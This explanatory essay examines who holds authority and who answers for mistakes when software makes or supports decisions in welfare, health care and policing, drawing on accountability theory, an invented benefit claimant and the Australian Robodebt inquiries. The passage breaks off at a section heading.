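# Automated decisions in health care, policing and social benefits: who holds authority and who answers for mistakes

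## What is delegated to machines, and what authority and responsibility mean

Automated decision-making is the use of software to make decisions about individual people, or to help an official or professional make them. Welfare agencies, hospitals, health insurers, immigration services and police forces use it to decide, for example, whether a claimant gets a benefit, how many hours of home care a disabled person receives, whether an insurer pays for a hospital stay, or whether a face on camera matches a photograph on a police watchlist. The law usually still names a person or a public body as the decision-maker. Critics doubt that the named person decides much in practice, and say that nobody answers for the result when it is wrong. Others reply that it is still possible to find someone who answers for it, and that officials working without software were often slower and more arbitrary.

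### Four ways to hand over a decision

Engineers have long treated automation as a matter of degree. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) distinguished four functions that a machine can take over partly or fully: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Decisions about people are simpler to classify by what remains for a person to do, which gives four arrangements.

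- In full automation, software fixes the outcome and nobody looks at the case beforehand. Norway's immigration directorate grants some citizenship applications this way and passes the rest to caseworkers, according to Palmiotto (2024), in *When Is a Decision Automated?*
- In data entry only, a person supplies the facts but may not change the result. A care assessor, for instance, fills in a questionnaire about a disabled person, and a formula turns the answers into weekly hours of help.
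- In decision support, a person decides after seeing a score, a match or a recommendation. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, describe a radiologist reading a head scan on which a program has marked suspect regions and estimated the probability of bleeding.
- In case selection, software only picks whose case somebody examines. In 2019 the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, began sorting couples who register to marry into green and red groups, and its officials investigate the red ones for sham marriage.

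The term "automated decision" covers both full automation and data entry only, because in both the software determines the outcome, even if a clerk typed in the facts or an official signed the letter. Case selection is harder to classify because the software alone determines whose file an official opens, while the official decides the rest. Binns and Veale (2021), in *Is That Your Final Decision?*, noted that lawyers had paid little attention to decisions with several stages, some automated and some manual.

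From 2015 to 2020 the Home Office used a tool that graded visa applicants into three levels of risk, partly by nationality, and officials looked more closely at those rated higher-risk. When two campaigning organisations challenged the tool, the department replied that it was "only used to allocate applications, not to decide them". That may have been true, but Palmiotto reports that applicants of certain nationalities were more likely to be refused and waited longer for an answer. The department withdrew the tool before a court could hear the case.

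*Social Protection Rights in the Age of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Frota, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of software: fixed rules, which apply a legal formula and predict nothing; predictive scores, which estimate an outcome from past data through a formula that a person can inspect; and machine-learning models, which find their own patterns in data and are much harder to explain. Language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, are machine-learning models that produce text in reply to ordinary requests. Any of these, however simple or sophisticated, can fill any of the four roles. For example, a fixed rule can refuse a claim or pick it for checking, and a language model can draft advice for a doctor or, if its owner allows, send out a refusal itself.

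Several of the worst failures involved only simple rules. Robodebt, the Australian scheme that raised false debts against welfare recipients, rested on the assumption that people earn their income evenly through the year. A smaller British case shows how such a rule comes about. Universal Credit, a benefit for people on low incomes, falls as the claimant's monthly earnings rise. To make this easy to automate, the regulations counted whatever pay arrived within the claimant's monthly assessment period. If payday fell on a weekend and the employer paid a few days early or late, two months' wages could fall in one period, and the benefit for that period would drop sharply. This problem was predictable from the calendar alone. *The application of public law values and principles in automated governance* (Sales, 2025), a lecture by a judge of the UK Supreme Court, recounts the government's defence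 that an automated calculation for many millions of claimants needed simple inputs. In 2020 the Court of Appeal held the rule irrational.

### Authority on paper and authority in practice

Formal authority is the legal power to make a decision. Effective authority is the practical ability to change its outcome, which requires time, information, skill and permission.

Economists worked out a version of this distinction for firms. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, modelled a superior who holds the right to decide and a subordinate who proposes projects. The superior learns enough to judge for herself with probability E, and the subordinate learns enough to make a proposal with probability e. Her best project is worth B to her. His favourite is worth αB to her on average, where α lies between 0 and 1 and measures how far their interests agree. Leaving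 aside the cost of her effort, she can expect

E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B

E·B is what she gains by knowing enough to choose, and the remainder comes from approving whatever he suggests. Approving blindly is sensible for her because his proposal is usually of some use, while a project picked at random could do real damage. If she has more files or less time, E falls and he makes more of the decisions in practice, even though her legal powers have not changed.

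The subordinate in this model is an employee. A program has no career to advance, though its designers and buyers have their own aims, and a caseworker cannot ask it to explain its reasoning. Otherwise the mechanism applies fairly directly to an official who sees a score, does not know how it was calculated and has a queue of cases waiting.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) lists four things a person needs to avert harm from a system: causal power (an available action that makes a difference), epistemic access (enough knowledge of the situation and the remedies), self-control (the ability to choose an action and follow it through) and fitting intentions (wanting to do the job properly). A stop button that does not work gives its user only a "pseudo-option", and so does an office where nobody acts on a reviewer's objections. Frota makes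 the same complaint about benefit agencies, where a caseworker may formally take part in each decision but lack the authority, time, information or incentive to challenge the software. European data-protection law tries to distinguish real oversight from nominal oversight by testing whether human involvement is meaningful.

Discretion is the room that rules leave an official or clinician to judge the individual case. The design of Serbia's Social Card, a welfare registry launched in 2022, reduced social workers' discretion by limiting their freedom to visit and check. By an estimate Frota cites, the registry excluded 22,000 to 27,000 people from support, often because of outdated records, such as cars long since sold for scrap. Discretion can also shift to other people. In its 2020 ruling on facial recognition in South Wales, the Court of Appeal objected that individual police officers had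 too much discretion over whom to look for and where.

A person overrides software when she replaces its result with her own. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output, or to stop checking, even when other evidence shows that the output is wrong. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, an article on hiring software, quotes a definition by Mosier and colleagues that covers two kinds of error. A person makes an omission error by missing a problem that the machine failed to flag, and a commission error by acting on an incorrect flag. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017), correct software alerts cut prescribing errors by 58.8 per cent, and incorrect ones raised them by 86.6 per cent. *Black Box Warning* (2023), on infectious-disease medicine, predicted the same problem with language models, whose false statements read as fluently as their true ones.

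Sterz and colleagues point out that people also override outputs that were right. The number of overrides alone is therefore weak evidence of how well an official checks a system's outputs, because an official who never overrides may not be paying attention or may have a very accurate tool.

### Blame, explanation and payment

"Responsible" can mean several things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* defines someone as morally responsible for an act if she is worthy of praise, blame or a similar reaction for it. Sterz and colleagues argue that causal power, epistemic access and self-control are together enough for moral responsibility. If they are right, moral responsibility follows effective authority fairly closely, and a person who holds only formal power may be the wrong one to blame. This raises two worries. One is the responsibility gap, a harm for which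 someone ought to be responsible but nobody meets the conditions. The other is the moral crumple zone, the person nearest the system who takes the blame for a failure she had little power to prevent.

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The actor can be a person or an organisation, and can owe an account without being to blame. The forum may be a parliament, a court, an auditor or ombudsman, a professional tribunal or, more loosely, an interest group. Consequences must be possible, but they need not follow every time. Publishing information is not enough on this view, because it does not oblige anyone in particular to examine it. Accountability also concerns conduct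 that has already taken place. A right of appeal, for example, can make an agency explain a refusal, but it does not give anyone the power to stop the refusal from being issued.

Bovens was writing about European government, not software, but his definition helps explain a warning from a 1979 IBM presentation, which *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making* (2023) reproduces on the Blog of the APA (American Philosophical Association): "a computer can never be held accountable". A program can print reasons, but no one can hold it to an obligation to explain or make it face consequences if a forum finds those reasons poor. People or organisations have to give the account, and usually many are involved, which Bovens calls the problem of many hands. He describes four ways for a forum to deal with it: treat the organisation as a single actor, make the person at the top answer for everyone,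 hold any member answerable for the whole, or judge each individual by his own contribution. He finds individual judgement the most morally adequate, but it is also the most laborious, especially when the contributors include a software vendor and a manager who left years ago.

Liability is the legal duty to pay for or repair a harm. It can fall on an organisation even when no individual is to blame. For example, a hospital may have to compensate a patient for a missed haemorrhage even though the radiologist acted as any competent colleague would have. This is one reason lawyers worry less than philosophers about finding the person to blame.

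### Why organisations automate, and why critics object

The most obvious reason to automate decisions is volume. After Brexit, Britain had to process applications from European residents who wanted to stay, and by March 2023 it had received more than 7.2 million. Palmiotto reports that software sorted them and assigned them to caseworkers. The next reason is cost, since a program works faster than staff and needs fewer of them. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer (2026), in *Germany*, add that automation lets civil servants concentrate on unusual cases and those that need judgement and empathy.

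Other reasons for delegating decisions to machines concern fairness. No immigration officer can compare today's reasoning with that of every past decision, and officials act on whim or prejudice, sometimes without noticing. Sales considers the consistency that software can provide a service to the rule of law. People have good historical reasons to distrust officials, and an objection to software is weak if it compares the software with an ideal caseworker.

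Sales pairs each benefit with a risk. For example, speed can bring rigidity, and a model that finds patterns no human would see may be impossible to explain in court. When a rule is applied consistently, a mistake in it affects everyone the rule covers. Recanati (2024), in *Automated Decision-Making in Government and the Risk to Democratic Norms*, objects that automated decisions appear more objective than they are. She cites Takaful, a Jordanian cash-transfer programme that disqualified people based on inaccurate signs of wealth such as electricity use. Poorer families may use more electricity because their appliances are old. She also objects to the secrecy that vendors justify by claiming intellectual property, and notes that people who lose a benefit often have little recourse.

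Much of this disagreement is about what agencies will do with the hours that automation saves. If they spend them on difficult cases, the German hope is reasonable. Sales suspects that tight budgets are driving adoption, in which case agencies may cut those hours instead.

### One claim in four versions

Ana, an invented claimant, cleans offices and applies for a benefit open to people earning under 1,000 a month. She earns 800, so she qualifies. But her employer paid her March wages on 1 April and her April wages on 30 April, so the agency's records show 1,600 for April, which makes her appear ineligible.

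Under full automation, a program compares an applicant's income of 1,600 with the limit of 1,000, and the agency sends a refusal that night. Nobody could have changed the result that day, because nobody saw it. The official who drafted the income rule and the contractor who coded it could have prevented the refusal, but they did their work months earlier. The agency as a whole has to explain the refusal, and it can do so exactly, because the refusal came from one rule and one number.

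If the clerk's role is only data entry, he types in Ana's payslips, notices the two dates and understands the mistake, but the form has no box for it. He could get the right answer by entering a false date, but he could lose his job for doing so. The agency still owes Ana the explanation, though she will probably complain to the clerk because he is the only person she has met.

Suppose instead that a caseworker decides, and her screen says "probably ineligible". She may lawfully award the benefit anyway, and if she checked the payslips, she would see that she should. But if she has eighty files to close in an eight-hour day, she has six minutes for each. If she must also write a justification whenever she overrides the system, but not when she agrees with it, she will probably refuse Ana. She must explain the refusal because she signed it. Whether she deserves blame depends a good deal on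 how little time she had, and the manager who set the quota should have to explain that.

When a program selects which cases to investigate, it can cause harm even if a person freely makes the final decision and gets it right. The program picks Ana's claim for a fraud check because two payments in a month look like a second job, and the agency holds back her money until the check is over. An investigator reads her payslips and clears her, but by then she has gone ten weeks without money. He can explain why he cleared her but not why the program picked her. Only the people who set the selection criteria could have kept the program from picking her, and they may refuse to disclose those criteria.

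In an invented case, the writer can stipulate facts such as the six minutes. Facts about real cases need evidence, and each kind of evidence supplies only some of them. Public inquiries can often compel documents and testimony, so they are good sources on who knew what and who could have stopped it, but governments call them after disasters and they don't show how often things go wrong. Court records contain sworn evidence alongside allegations that no judge has yet tested. Official figures on refusals show scale, though the overturn rate, the share of appealed decisions that a reviewer reverses, covers only the people who appealed. In an experiment, the researcher knows the right answer and controls the advice, and so can isolate the advice's effect, but the participants usually have nothing at stake. Field studies record what working officials and clinicians do with a real tool, often with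 no correct answer for comparison. Surveys and mock juries show whom people blame, who may not be the people who deserve it.

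## Philosophical arguments about whether responsibility is lost

Political theorists were asking who answers for the mistakes of large organisations well before software caused any of them. Dennis Thompson named the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). He starts from the ordinary view that a person is responsible for an outcome if something she did or failed to do helped cause it, and she acted neither in ignorance nor under compulsion. In a government department, many people each contribute a little to a decision, and few of them know all of it or could have changed it alone, so it is hard, even in principle, to find anyone who meets these conditions for the outcome as a whole.

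Like Bovens after him, Thompson prefers to judge individuals by what they did. Always blaming the person at the top punishes some people for acts they had no part in, and blaming the whole organisation treats the minister and the typist alike. He also examines individuals' excuses closely. An official who signed a form can still be judged for signing it, even if somebody else would have signed it anyway.

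Thompson (2014) argues in *Responsibility for Failures of Government* that responsibility is easier to assign when outcomes are described more narrowly. Even if nobody caused "the damage from the oil spill", a few identifiable people failed to take the usual precautions when drilling the well. He also limits the excuse of ignorance, because some kinds of error are so common in organisations that any competent official should expect them. The same method applies to Ana, the invented cleaner who was refused a benefit when two of her wage payments fell in one month. Nobody obviously caused her to lose the benefit, but only a handful of people could have checked the income rule against a calendar.

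This approach doesn't solve the whole problem. The harm an organisation does can be larger than all the individual faults put together, and nobody is left to blame for the rest. For such cases Thompson would appoint named overseers who must monitor the organisation's structure and recommend repairs, so that people know whom to hold responsible next time. He still wants investigators to establish who did what. The commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 deliberately blamed no individual, and he thinks its recommendations suffered, because reformers couldn't tell which jobs needed redesigning.

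### Computers as an excuse

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability in computing. The first is "many hands", meaning that so many people contribute to a system that it is hard to tell who is responsible when it fails. The second is the "bug". Developers treat errors as unavoidable, so no one seems to be at fault for any particular one. The third is that people blame the computer as if it were a moral agent. The fourth is that companies own their software but disclaim liability for what it does. Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching resource from the University of Texas, applies all four to the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, some of them fatal.

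Nissenbaum concludes that computerised societies are losing accountability. Most of her evidence concerns people's habits and contracts, which people can change. One such habit is using bugs as an excuse. All large programs contain errors, but whether someone is to blame for a particular error depends on whether reasonable testing would have caught it. Similarly, a drunk driver is to blame for a death he causes, even though some road deaths are certain to happen. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), including Nissenbaum, re-examined the four barriers for systems that learn from data and judged that the work of restoring accountability was still incomplete.

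### Discretion moves to the designers

The political scientist Michael Lipsky used the term "street-level bureaucrats" for public employees who deal with citizens directly and have substantial discretion. Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, describe how such officials once awarded student grants in the Netherlands. They knew many of the students and sometimes phoned to ask how they were doing. They might also give a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes, and one head of department refused to fund students after seeing one arrive by car.

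Bureaucracies began using computers in the 1960s, at first to store files and print letters. Each further step that computers took over had to be standardised, which left officials less room for judgement. Bovens and Zouridis call the result a screen-level bureaucracy, in which staff still meet citizens but work through fixed templates and decision trees. In a system-level bureaucracy, software decides nearly all cases, and the important people are the analysts and programmers who build it.

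One worry about automated decisions concerns who exercises discretion. Laws never settle every detail, and whoever settles the rest has discretion. A caseworker does this one case at a time, while the people who design a program must do it in advance for everybody. Supervisors, internal lawyers and courts developed their checks to restrain individual officials, and those checks do not easily reach a choice that a designer made years before the case arose.

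*Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) reports that computers made 77 per cent of Dutch child-benefit decisions in 2014, and that they decide about 90 per cent of the 11 million tax returns filed each year. The tax computer's figure for a person's income goes into a national database, and other agencies use it for their own means tests. Someone could therefore lose several benefits because of one mistake in that figure, each from an agency that had only copied it.

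The evidence that discretion has moved is less clear than these figures suggest. Zouridis and colleagues also report research on inspectors who found ways to keep their discretion, and a study by Jorna and Wagenaar in which front-line discretion had become hidden but had not disappeared. Child benefit is a fairly easy case for a computer because it depends largely on facts such as a child's age, and civil servants still handle claims with an international element. But designers do have a kind of power that no caseworker had. Ji (2026) points out in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* that authority often begins before any decision, when somebody chooses to treat predicted cost as a measure of need.

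The legal philosopher John Danaher argued in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016) that a public decision procedure is legitimate only if people can take some part in it and understand it. In his view, relying on algorithms that few people can follow reduces both participation and understanding, which threatens legitimacy even if the algorithms produce better results than officials did. He called government of this kind "algocracy" and doubted that either resisting it or adapting people to it would fully remove the threat.

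On this view Ana could have a complaint even if the agency had paid her. But automated decisions need to be compared with what came before them. A Dutch student in the 1950s had no part in deciding her grant and could hardly have guessed that sewing was a factor. A short published income rule is easier to understand than the way her grant was decided. Danaher's argument seems strong against secret or machine-learned systems but weak against simple formulas that anybody can read.

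### Machines that nobody can predict

The arguments so far would apply to an organisation that used only paper, or to one with very simple software. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, thought that machines which learn had created a new difficulty. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if she had control over it, which means that she knew the relevant facts and could freely choose between different actions.
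2. Some machines go on learning while in use, and neither the maker nor the operator can predict or control their behaviour well enough to meet that condition.
3. So there is some harm for which nobody can fairly be responsible.

Matthias considers it unrealistic for society to do without such machines. One of his examples is a set of lifts in an office tower. The software learns from the traffic in the building, for example by moving idle lifts to the 34th floor when there is a conference there. It learns by trial and error, so it cannot work without making errors. One day it leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and she misses an expensive meeting. The manufacturer could not have foreseen that particular delay, because the software had changed its own settings since it left the factory.

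The argument does not cover fixed rules, as Matthias says. He holds that a programmer who writes each instruction by hand controls every detail and can rightly answer for any misbehaviour. This is somewhat hard on programmers, who may have faithfully coded a bad rule that a ministry gave them. But somebody could have foreseen what the rule would do. Ana's refusal, the payday problem in Universal Credit and Robodebt all came from arithmetic that a person could have worked through on paper beforehand, so if nobody answers for failures like these, the machines' unpredictability is not the reason.

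A risk score that a developer trains once and then leaves unchanged is an intermediate case. The developer may be unable to say why it rates one claimant above another, but she can test it on thousands of old cases before it affects anyone's income and see which people it rates wrongly.

Even for machines that keep learning, premise 2 does not distinguish between foreseeing a particular error and foreseeing that errors will happen. The lift company could not predict this delay, but it knew that there would be delays. Matthias replies that a statistical fact about lifts in general does not guarantee that any one lift will avoid error, and so does not help settle responsibility. But a guarantee seems unnecessary, since we regularly blame people for putting others at risk even when they could not have known who would get hurt. Matthias allows that the maker might be responsible for selling the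 lifts without proper warnings, but he treats this as a separate point. For public agencies it may well be the main point, because somebody chose to put the system into use.

### Blame in the wrong place

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish was concerned with people who get too much blame. She compared the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The operator takes the blame for a failure, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. Elish argues that automation takes away much of operators' control, but people still expect them to be in control and so blame them when something goes wrong.

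Elish's cases include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a light on the control panel suggested that a valve had closed when it had stuck open. Another is the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447, which killed 228 people. Ice had blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand with confusing information. These cases show that the pattern can occur, but not how common it is, because Elish chose accidents that illustrate it. The pilots also made serious errors, and a person with limited control may still deserve some blame.

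In *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024), Dan Davies, a former investment bank analyst, describes organisations in which nobody is held to blame. He starts from a principle close to the idea of effective authority: a person can be accountable for a decision only as far as she can change it. Organisations hand decisions to rule books and computer systems that their front-line staff can't change, and complaints never reach the people who could change the rules. Davies calls this an accountability sink. In one of his examples, airline staff at Schiphol airport in 1999 killed 440 squirrels in an industrial shredder because the animals had arrived without the right papers and the policy allowed no exceptions.

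A rule without exceptions is not always an accountability sink. The Dutch official who turned against students with cars needed a rule he could not change. The problem in Davies's examples is that information about mistakes does not reach anyone who can change the rule. An agency could bind its clerks strictly and still have someone with the power to amend the rule read the complaints each week.

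### Four things that can go missing

In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) distinguish four gaps and argue that people in these debates use one word for these different losses.

| Gap | What is missing | Their example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Somebody who deserves blame for a wrong | An avoidable crash of an automated car that no individual could have predicted or prevented |
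| Moral accountability | A person who can explain her own reasons to others | A doctor who cannot tell a patient the reasons for a diagnosis |
| Public accountability | Public officials who can explain their actions to a public forum | A government that bases decisions on a private company's system |
| Active responsibility | People who know their duty to prevent harm, and are able and willing to do it | Engineers or managers who look only at the technical benefits |

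Matthias is mainly concerned about the culpability gap. Bovens and Zouridis, and Danaher in his work on algocracy, are closer to the public accountability gap, which would worry them even if nothing had gone wrong. Nissenbaum's point about bugs is closely related to active responsibility, since developers who regard errors as inevitable have less reason to look for them. Davies is also concerned with public accountability, and with the learning that should follow from complaints. Elish's crumple zone doesn't fit the table very well, because in her cases people do assign blame, but to the wrong person.

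Closing one of these gaps may leave another open. If the agency refuses Ana under a fixed rule, it can explain the refusal exactly, but it may be hard to find an individual who deserves blame. Now suppose the refusal came from a machine-learning system that the agency's director bought after her staff warned her it was unreliable. The director is an obvious person to blame, but nobody can tell Ana why the system turned her down.

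Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think that bureaucracies and companies could always produce a culpability gap, so learning machines didn't create it, but that opaque software makes it worse. They consider the gap a problem because people who can expect to escape blame have less incentive to be careful, and victims may find it harder to get compensation. Victims may also be angry with no one who is properly to blame, which, as Danaher noted in another paper, can tempt the public to look for a scapegoat. If he is right, a culpability gap could help produce Elish's crumple zone.

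### Doubts about the gap

Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller accept that no one will be to blame for some harm, but they deny that this is new. Bridges occasionally collapse even though everyone took reasonable care, and society accepts this. They think the same should hold for machines, as long as both the risk to each person and the total risk are as low as technology allows. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that this assumes agreement on what reasonable care means. Engineers and courts have had a long time to settle that for bridges, but they are still arguing about it for learning systems. The two also object that this approach would leave experts to decide whether experts had done enough. They point out that courts judging medical negligence have been moving away from relying only on doctors' opinions of other doctors.

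Daniel Tigard goes further in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021). He argues that holding someone responsible can take several forms. We may judge what an act reveals about a person's character, ask for her reasons, or respond with anger and sanctions. If one form is out of place, another may still be appropriate. Some can extend to machines, since people can demand an explanation of a system's output and restrict or correct the system. Tigard therefore thinks Matthias was wrong to infer from the failure of one form that responsibility as a whole had been lost.

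This is a fair criticism of Matthias, who explicitly treats moral and legal responsibility together for most of his paper. It is less convincing about machines. An engineer who corrects a program has repaired it, but the program has not faced consequences in the sense Bovens's definition of accountability requires. Ana may well get an explanation and a corrected system and still reasonably ask whether anyone did wrong.

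In *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps* (2022), Peter Königs challenges people who believe in such gaps to say more precisely when they occur, because on any plausible view a person doesn't escape responsibility merely by letting a machine act for her. He also asks them to explain why the gaps matter. He finds the fear of bad consequences, including weaker incentives to take care, insufficient to show this. He has a point, since a company that is liable for harm even when no individual is to blame has a reason to prevent it.

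Liability serves some of the purposes of blame, but probably not all of them. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci note that it usually requires provable harm, and that a rich company may simply pay. Public agencies pay compensation out of taxes, so the official who approved a bad system may lose nothing. Königs's first challenge seems to me the harder one to meet. A minister or manager decided to use the system behind most automated decisions in welfare and policing, and anyone who believes there is a responsibility gap has to explain why that choice isn't enough to make that person responsible.

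Danaher later came to think some gaps are good. In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), he considers decisions in which every option sacrifices something important, such as which of two patients should get the only intensive-care bed. The doctor can pretend the choice was easy, hand it to someone else, or make it and live with the result. All three have drawbacks, and handing the decision to another person just moves the burden. A machine feels no guilt, so delegating to it may burden people less, but only if they accept that nobody is to blame afterwards.

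The argument applies to fewer cases than it might seem. The agency's refusal to pay Ana involved no tragic choice, because she met the conditions and should have been paid. Even in the case of the two patients, somebody decided how many beds the hospital would have, and that decision can be criticized whatever the machine does.

### Meaningful human control over one refusal

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci themselves propose meaningful human control, an idea that first arose in debates about autonomous weapons. They use a version that Santoni de Sio developed earlier with Jeroen van den Hoven. Its two conditions both apply to the whole arrangement of people, software and organisation.

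- Tracking: the arrangement responds to the relevant reasons of the relevant people, and to the relevant facts.
- Tracing: for each relevant action, at least one person involved in design, development or use understands what the system can and cannot do, and is both aware that she may have to answer for it and able to fulfil that role.

The agency's refusal of Ana's claim fails the tracking condition because its program responded to the dates on which her employer paid her, which have nothing to do with need. Adding a clerk might not help if his form has no box for what he notices. According to the Blog of the APA, a computer cannot take account of information it isn't equipped to receive. But if the rule assigned wages to the month in which people earned them, the agency could meet the condition in Ana's case without a human reviewer.

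Whether the tracing condition holds depends on who knew what. Suppose the official who drafted the income rule understood the problem with paydays, knew she would have to answer for it, and had the power to fix it. Then the condition holds, and she can properly be blamed. But suppose the drafter never thought about paydays, the contractor noticed the problem but had no say over the rule, and the clerk who sees it every month can't reach either of them. Then nobody has both the knowledge and the power to act on it, and one line of arithmetic has produced a culpability gap. Thompson would add that a competent drafter ought to have thought of paydays, and the tracing condition leaves it rather unclear how much that should count.

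The weak point of tracking is that it requires a system to respond to "relevant" reasons but doesn't rank them. The British government's wish for simple inputs to Universal Credit was a real reason, and the system responded to it perfectly. Any argument that the claimant's need matters more has to draw on the purpose of the benefit, or on law or justice. An agency that follows the theory and lists the people involved and their reasons can still find conflicts that nobody had noticed.

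### Who gets the blame if each theory is right

If Matthias is right, investigators of a failure should sometimes find that everyone involved has an honest excuse, because they took care and no one could have known it would happen. This should happen with systems that learn and hardly ever with fixed rules. Thompson's problem of many hands could leave nobody to blame with either kind of system, and should be worst where many offices and contractors shared the work. Davies would expect front-line staff to have heard about the error early and often, but to have had no way to tell anyone with the power to correct it.

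Elish's theory implies that the nearest person, such as the caseworker or the police officer, is punished and criticized even when documents show that others had more control. The safety driver of an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 may be an example. Prosecutors charged her, although Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that the company and the state authorities shared responsibility for putting the car on the road. If Bovens and Zouridis are right, designers and managers probably make the decisive choices, in specifications and meetings. Königs's challenge makes it likely that some of them know enough to deserve blame, whether or not anyone blames them.

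These predictions concern different questions and need different evidence. Matthias's is about who deserves blame, so a survey in which the public blames a programmer would not refute it, but documents showing what the programmer knew might. Elish's is about who actually gets blamed, so surveys and mock juries can test it directly, provided the researchers also establish how much control each person had.

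## Public inquiries into automated benefit decisions

Several of these predictions depend on what people knew at the time. The best evidence of that is in emails, legal advice and briefing papers, which agencies rarely publish but public inquiries can demand. The fullest such record concerns Australia's Robodebt scheme. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023, and other bodies have since reviewed much of the same evidence.

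### How Robodebt made a debt

Australians on benefits report their earnings every fortnight, and the law bases each fortnight's benefit on that fortnight's earnings. From July 2015 to November 2019 the Department of Human Services checked these reports against tax records. The tax office held totals for longer periods, often a whole year, so the department's software spread each total evenly over the fortnights, a method officials called income averaging.

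Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half, truthfully reporting no earnings. Her income for the year is 13 × A$2,000, or A$26,000, which the software divides by 26 to get A$1,000 a fortnight. She therefore appears to have hidden A$1,000 in each of her thirteen fortnights on benefits. The average is also too low for the months when she had a job, but she received no benefit then, so the two errors do not cancel out. An expert who reported to the Royal Commission pointed out on Austaxpolicy, a tax policy site, that averaging works particularly badly for students because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide.

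Before 2015, a compliance officer examined the file, contacted the recipient and could use legal powers to get pay records from her employer. Officers averaged income "relatively seldom, usually by agreement with the recipient", the Royal Commission found in a passage quoted by the legal magazine LSJ. Robodebt removed the officer and, as the Royal Commission explained in a passage reposted by Self-Employed Australia, the department now gave the recipient an income figure and left her to disprove it. If she failed, it automatically raised a debt and could add a 10 per cent penalty. The department went back as far as the 2010–11 tax year, so some people had to find payslips from employers they had left years before.

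The savings depended on leaving out the officer's review. Information Age, a technology magazine, reports that the department hoped to carry out as many checks in a week as it usually did in a year. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), officials projected 866,857 checks and savings of about A$1 billion, and only automatic averaging could have produced savings on that scale. Restoring the officer's review would probably have eliminated most of the savings.

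In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, the Federal Court judge Beach (2026) wrote that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion in debts from about 433,000 people. It collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them.

### Who knew that averaging was unlawful

In late 2014 lawyers in the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits law, warned that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation, and policy staff there warned that the resulting debts might be wrong. In February 2015 officials told two ministers in a briefing minute that the plan would need a change in the law. One of them, Scott Morrison, then social services minister and later prime minister, signed the minute and agreed that the departments should develop the idea. On 25 March a Cabinet committee approved a proposal that did not mention averaging.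 Its drafters had written that no new law was necessary and that the method of assessing income would not change.

The Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission in a sealed chapter. Canberra Daily's *Revealed* reported that the government has since released the chapter. The two commissions reached different conclusions about the six people.

| Person and post | Royal Commission, 2023 | National Anti-Corruption Commission, 2026 |
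|---|---|---|
| Mark Withnell, general manager, Human Services | Knew that the Cabinet proposal hid averaging and the legal problem, and helped to word it | Corrupt conduct: deliberately told Social Services officials that the plan would not involve averaging |
| Serena Wilson, deputy secretary, Social Services | Knowingly gave the Ombudsman a false account in 2017 | Corrupt conduct: intentionally misled the Ombudsman |
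| Catherine Halbert, senior official, Social Services | Knowingly gave the Ombudsman a false account in 2017 | No corrupt conduct |
| Annette Musolino, chief counsel, Human Services | Dishonestly held back legal advice in 2017 and overstated the case for averaging in 2018 | No corrupt conduct |
| Kathryn Campbell, head of Human Services | Was knowingly involved in misleading the Cabinet committee, and tried to keep the scheme's unlawfulness from the Ombudsman | No corrupt conduct |
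| Scott Morrison, social services minister | Let Cabinet be misled by not asking why the legal warning had gone, possibly dishonestly | No corrupt conduct |

The two commissions disagreed mostly about how much Morrison, as a minister, had to notice. The Royal Commission thought he should have asked why a plan that needed new legislation in February no longer needed it in March. The National Anti-Corruption Commission replied that departments often changed their minds while developing proposals, and that ministers treated the final version as the department heads' assurance that everything was in order. This proposal was one of 51 from a single portfolio, and the committee sat for four to six hours at a time over six to eight weeks.

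That closely describes the superior in Aghion and Tirole's model, who has so many files that she approves what her subordinates put in front of her. The caseworker with six minutes for Ana's claim has the same excuse. I think it plausibly explains why the minister didn't notice, but it doesn't show that he had nothing to answer for. The anti-corruption body cleared him only of personal dishonesty, which it treated as separate from a minister's duty to answer for his department.

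The two bodies also disagree about what would have happened if he had asked, and no document can settle this because the conversation never took place. According to the Royal Commission, Wilson would have told him that Human Services had apparently dropped averaging, which he knew to be untrue. In the later version, officials would have told him that Social Services now better understood how the plan complied with the law, and he could reasonably have accepted that.

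Other ministers defended the scheme once it was running. The Royal Commission found that Alan Tudge, who became human services minister in 2016, used recipients' information in the media to discourage criticism, which it called an abuse of power. It also found that another minister, Stuart Robert, cited statistics about the debts "which he knew could not be right", a phrase that Shorten, a later minister, quoted from its report.

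### Two warnings that changed nothing

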